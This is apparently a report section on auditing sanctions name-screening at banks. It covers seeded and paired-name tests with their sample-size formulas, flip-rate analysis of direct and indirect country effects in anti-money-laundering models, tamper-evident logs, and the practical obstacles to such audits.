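Rereading alerts works better when there are fewer of them. Huyut argues that banks should draw their review samples from the alerts a model clears, because a wrong clearance lets a listed person through. If a fixed rule has already compared the birth dates, the model's mistakes can only be among the alerts it cleared because of the name. If there were 500 of those, rereading them all at £20 each would cost £10,000.

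### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor invents customers who correspond to real list entries and alters their names and dates in the ways that real records vary. She submits them through the ordinary application process. She knows that each one should reach a second reviewer, so she can count the ones that do not. The number of cases that gives her a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss is

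seeded cases = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − miss rate)

| True miss rate | Seeded cases needed |
|---|---|
| 31% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |

With 150 cases, an auditor can detect a miss rate of 2%, which the sample of 1,000 real clearances would almost certainly fail to reveal. But she cannot measure the rate precisely, because three misses in 150 would be compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 5.7%.

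Comparing two reviewers takes more cases than measuring one. If a model wrongly clears 2% of listed people and human reviewers wrongly clear 1%, an auditor would need about 2,300 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 minutes a case, the human reviews would take about 460 hours. A large bank could spare the staff time, and the audit would supply the human error rate that the published research lacks.

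An average over all names can hide a serious weakness. Huyut's letter-based search, for example, missed 31% of listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. An auditor who tested 150 cases for each of his six kinds of name variation would need 900 in total. The first row of the table shows that a weakness as large as the one he found would appear within about nine cases, if the audit included that kind of name.

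The seeds also have to enter at the beginning of the process. In Huyut's test, the search missed 6.9% of the listed people, and the models then wrongly cleared about 2% of the rest. An audit that gave the models finished alerts would have found only about a fifth of these errors. The FCA describes a wholesale bank where a failed data feed left a set of transactions unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring did not reveal the fault, which the bank found only in a later internal review. One seeded payment a day through the same feed would have exposed it on the first day.

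Supervisors could use the same method for false matches. The auditor adds invented innocent customers, such as a Samira Haddad whose birth date is 24 years from the listed Samira Hadad's, and counts how many the bank delays, questions or refuses. She can also record how long each one waits. The wait seems to matter, because in published data on British firms, 44% told the FCA that they settle name alerts within one working day on average, while more than a quarter take three to five days.

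A test needs correct reference data to give reliable results. Faulty birth dates later reversed Huyut's conclusion about safety, and his pilot had already shown signs of them. The simple date rule should not have missed anyone, but two faulty records raised its miss rate to 1.8%, and he did not investigate. Auditors can run a rule like this on their seeds first and trace every miss before they test the real system.

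### Paired-name tests

A paired-name test compares records that are identical except for the name. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the system flags two groups, the number of records needed in each group is

records per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist.

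| Flag rates of the two groups | Records needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 4% | 420 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,050 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 |

Software can process a few thousand records cheaply, so large differences are easy to test for. The records need to contain many different names, however. If an auditor uses ten Arabic names 105 times each, one unusual name can distort the result, as it could in MortarBench.

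The meaning of a difference between groups of names depends on where in the process the auditor measures it. If she submits Arabic and German names to the first search, the Arabic names will probably trigger more alerts because the list contains more Arabic names. This shows who bears the burden, but it does not prove that the software treats the names differently. To test for that, she has to keep the evidence equal. She can build one alert from Haddad and Hadad and another from a Hannah Schmidt and a listed Hannah Schmitt, each with birth dates 24 years apart and surnames one letter apart. Under the bank's policy, a reviewer should clear both. If the model clears the Schmidt alerts more often over a thousand such pairs, the contents of the list cannot explain the difference.

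### Flip rates and the reasons behind them

An auditor can also change one field in real records and see whether the decision changes. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, did this with software that looks for suspicious payments. They call the result the flip rate:

flip rate = records whose result changes when the field changes ÷ all records

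A flip rate measures how sensitive a system is to a field such as the customer's country, but not whether changing that field makes a flag more or less likely, or why. Multerer and colleagues therefore separate the direct effect of the country label from the indirect effect of behaviour that differs between countries, such as how often people make payments. A bank may regard such behaviour as legitimate evidence.

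Suppose a bank compares customers whose records show Belgium with customers whose records show Lebanon. The figures are invented.

| Country in the record | Payment behaviour typical of | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Belgium | 1.0% |
| Lebanon | Belgium | 1.6% |
| Lebanon | Lebanon | 2.0% |

The total effect is 1.0 percentage point. Changing only the label adds 0.6 points, which is the direct effect, and changing the behaviour as well adds the other 0.4. A bank that knew only the first and last rows could claim that Lebanese customers' behaviour explains the whole difference, when it explains less than half.

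Multerer and colleagues used IBM's synthetic payment data, with about 5 million transactions from 515,088 accounts, of which 0.1% were suspicious. The data did not include countries, so they assigned one to each account based on the bank's name or, failing that, its most common currency. They measured an account's behaviour by combining the number and total value of its transactions. They trained three programs, one based on decision trees and two on neural networks that treat payments as links between accounts. They also reset every sender's country to the United States.

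| | Decision trees (XGBoost) | Neural network GIN | Neural network PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score without country and behaviour | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| F1 score with both | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Flip rate | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Median total effect, 21 countries | +49% | −22% | −6% |
| Median direct effect | −1% | −14% | +9% |
| Median indirect effect | +51% | −14% | −15% |
| Range of direct effects | −53% to +43% | −79% to +590% | −14% to +46% |

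The effects are changes in the flag rate relative to the rate for the United States. The programs flag at most a few transactions per thousand, so one or two changed decisions per thousand is a large flip rate.

The decision trees flagged senders from a typical country about 50% more often than American senders, almost entirely because of the foreign senders' behaviour. Comparing flag rates alone would have made the decision trees look the most biased. GIN's median effects look mild, but for one country the label alone raised the flag rate to almost seven times the American rate. In the simulation, 0.45% of that country's transactions were suspicious, compared with 0.10% for the United States, so GIN had learned a real pattern in the data. Separating the effect of the label from that of behaviour shows how the program uses the pattern, but whether it may do so depends on the law or the bank's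 policy.

GIN gained the most from the extra information and depended most on the country label, which Multerer and colleagues present as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Three programs are too few to establish a rule, and the effects were mostly small for PNA, the most accurate of them. The country names are arbitrary because the data are simulated, and the split depends on assumptions about which differences in behaviour a country causes. Resetting American senders to the United States should change nothing, but it changed a few of the neural networks' decisions because it altered how the programs scaled their inputs. Auditors need to measure this background rate and compare other flip rates with it.

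The method suits name screening when the written policy specifies which fields matter. Huyut's policy does not allow a reviewer to clear an alert on nationality alone, and Haddad's birth date is enough to clear hers. If an auditor changes her nationality from Belgian to Lebanese or Syrian and the model's decision changes, the model has violated the policy, and the auditor can show this without a causal theory.

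### Checking for misuse

Of the four routes to misuse, these tests would directly expose only a changed threshold. Someone could add a journalist to a list, look up a neighbour or send customers' details to another agency even if the software were perfectly accurate. To detect such misuse, auditors have to examine the records that people leave behind.

Auditors can recheck a random sample of list entries against their sources, as the US Justice Department's auditors did with 105 watchlist records in 2007. Sampling works for widespread problems but can easily miss a single bad entry. If 5% of the 2,000 entries on a bank's internal list were unjustified, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the only bad entry was a journalist's, the same sample would have a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should also read every entry on a journalist, politician or activist,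 and every entry with no source. This would be easier if banks followed the Wolfsberg Group's advice on internal lists, which is that only appropriate people should be able to add entries, that entries should meet minimum data standards, and that they should ideally apply for a fixed period.

Auditors can check every search instead of a sample. AMLA's draft would require a bank to screen someone when it takes on a new customer, when a list changes, or when a customer's details change significantly. A program can try to link each search in the log to one of these events, a payment or a scheduled check, and give the auditor the searches it can't link. These would include an employee's search for a neighbour who never applied for an account.

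The auditor needs a log of changes to thresholds and model instructions in which any later edit can be detected. One method adds to each log entry a hash, a short code that a program computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If someone edits an old entry, its code and all later codes no longer match. An insider with full access could recompute all the codes, so the bank has to regularly deposit the latest one with someone outside the bank, such as its supervisor. Huyut used hashes in a similar way to prove that he had fixed his hypotheses before running his test.

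New York's rule comes closest to requiring such an audit. It requires banks to have policies ensuring that changes to the program are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited". An auditor could also rerun the same set of paired-name records after each change. If someone lowered the threshold only for Arabic names and the false alert rate for those names rose from 1% to 4%, a test with 420 records per group would probably detect the change, even though the bank's total alerts would rise by only about 15%.

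| Route | Record left | Test | Who could run it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding critics to a list | Entry with author, date and source | Recheck a random sample and all sensitive entries | Internal audit, or an inspector with access to a government's files | An accurate entry that someone added out of spite |
| Looking up people who are not customers | Search log | Link every search to a customer event | Internal audit | Searches on another tool, or under an invented application |
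| Passing identity data to another agency | Request, agreement and transfer log | Compare what the sender sent with what the law and the request allowed | Data protection authority, court or national audit office | What the receiving agency does with the data later |
| Changing settings to flag one group | Log of thresholds and instructions | Check the hashes and repeat the paired-name test | Internal audit or the supervisor | A change that someone reversed between tests, or an ordinary-looking rule aimed at one person |

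Banks and governments could also publish the number of flags, appeals and reversals for each group of customers. In the example of the lowered threshold, these figures would show that alerts on Arabic names had quadrupled. Reversal rates are harder to interpret. If a bank reverses 60% of the refusals that one group contests and 20% of those that another contests, it may be treating the first group worse, or the second group may contest weaker cases. The published figures would have to leave out very small groups, because a count of one could identify a person.

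### Obstacles

#### Access

Auditors need to run records through the whole system, including the part that banks bought, which many banks do not understand. The FCA found that some firms relied too heavily on their vendors' assurances, and that some firms or vendors had excluded whole categories of listed names with no recent review. Outsiders can test less, because although anyone can type pairs of names into OFAC's public search page and compare the scores, the page does not show what a bank's reviewers do next. Submitting invented customers to a bank without its consent would probably be fraud, so the bank or its supervisor has to authorise the test. Even an authorised auditor might report only to the team whose work she examined, since that is the minimum in the Wolfsberg guidance.

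#### Secrecy

An auditor can usually read the file on a suspected customer but, because of the ban on tipping off, cannot ask the customer whether it is accurate. Totals by group avoid most of this problem because they name nobody. Governments may still withhold totals for their own lists, as American agencies did in GAO's review of the terrorist watchlist.

#### Data on ethnicity

A bank cannot count its errors by ethnic group if it does not know its customers' ethnicity. Ethnicity is sensitive data under European law, and customers may reasonably object to giving it to an institution that can close their accounts. Banks already collect nationality and place of birth, so they can publish counts by those fields, but the counts would miss people like a daughter of Haddad's who was born in Antwerp as a Belgian citizen and has the same surname. Software can guess ethnicity from names, but its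 errors would affect the results. The paired-name test avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the names and invents the customers.

#### Leaked test cases

A vendor that knows the seeded names can tune its software to catch only those names. The FCA reports that performance improved during its testing, but the published figures don't show whether firms repaired their systems or learned what the tests looked like. Published results also help people who want to avoid detection. The FCA's report describes the kinds of names that systems miss, which is useful both to a bank that has not checked and to a sanctioned person deciding how to fill in a form. Supervisors can limit the damage by publishing the types of variation, keeping the actual names secret and writing new ones for each round. Huyut published all his invented customers so that others could check his work, which means nobody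 can use them for a surprise test.

Reviewers may also recognise seeded test cases. Analysts at one wholesale bank skipped mandatory checks because they were under pressure to meet targets, according to the FCA. If they could tell which cases were tests, they might do the checks properly only on those.

#### A state that controls both the list and the auditor

All these methods assume that the auditor can report what she finds. A bank's auditor can confirm that the bank correctly matched a customer to a government list, but she cannot see the government's reasons for listing him. If the government appoints the inspectors, it can dismiss them, as President Trump did with three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Tamper-evident logs help little if the only outsider holding the codes answers to the same ministry.

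In such a country, the evidence has to be kept somewhere the government does not control. Banks could deposit their log codes with a foreign parent company or a supervisor in another country, if local law allowed it. Database companies abroad can compare a published list with independent reporting and mark the entries that name activists or journalists, so that foreign banks do not treat those people as ordinary criminals. Outsiders cannot check a secret list this way, so they usually have to rely on a leak, a court order or a person whom officials have already stopped.
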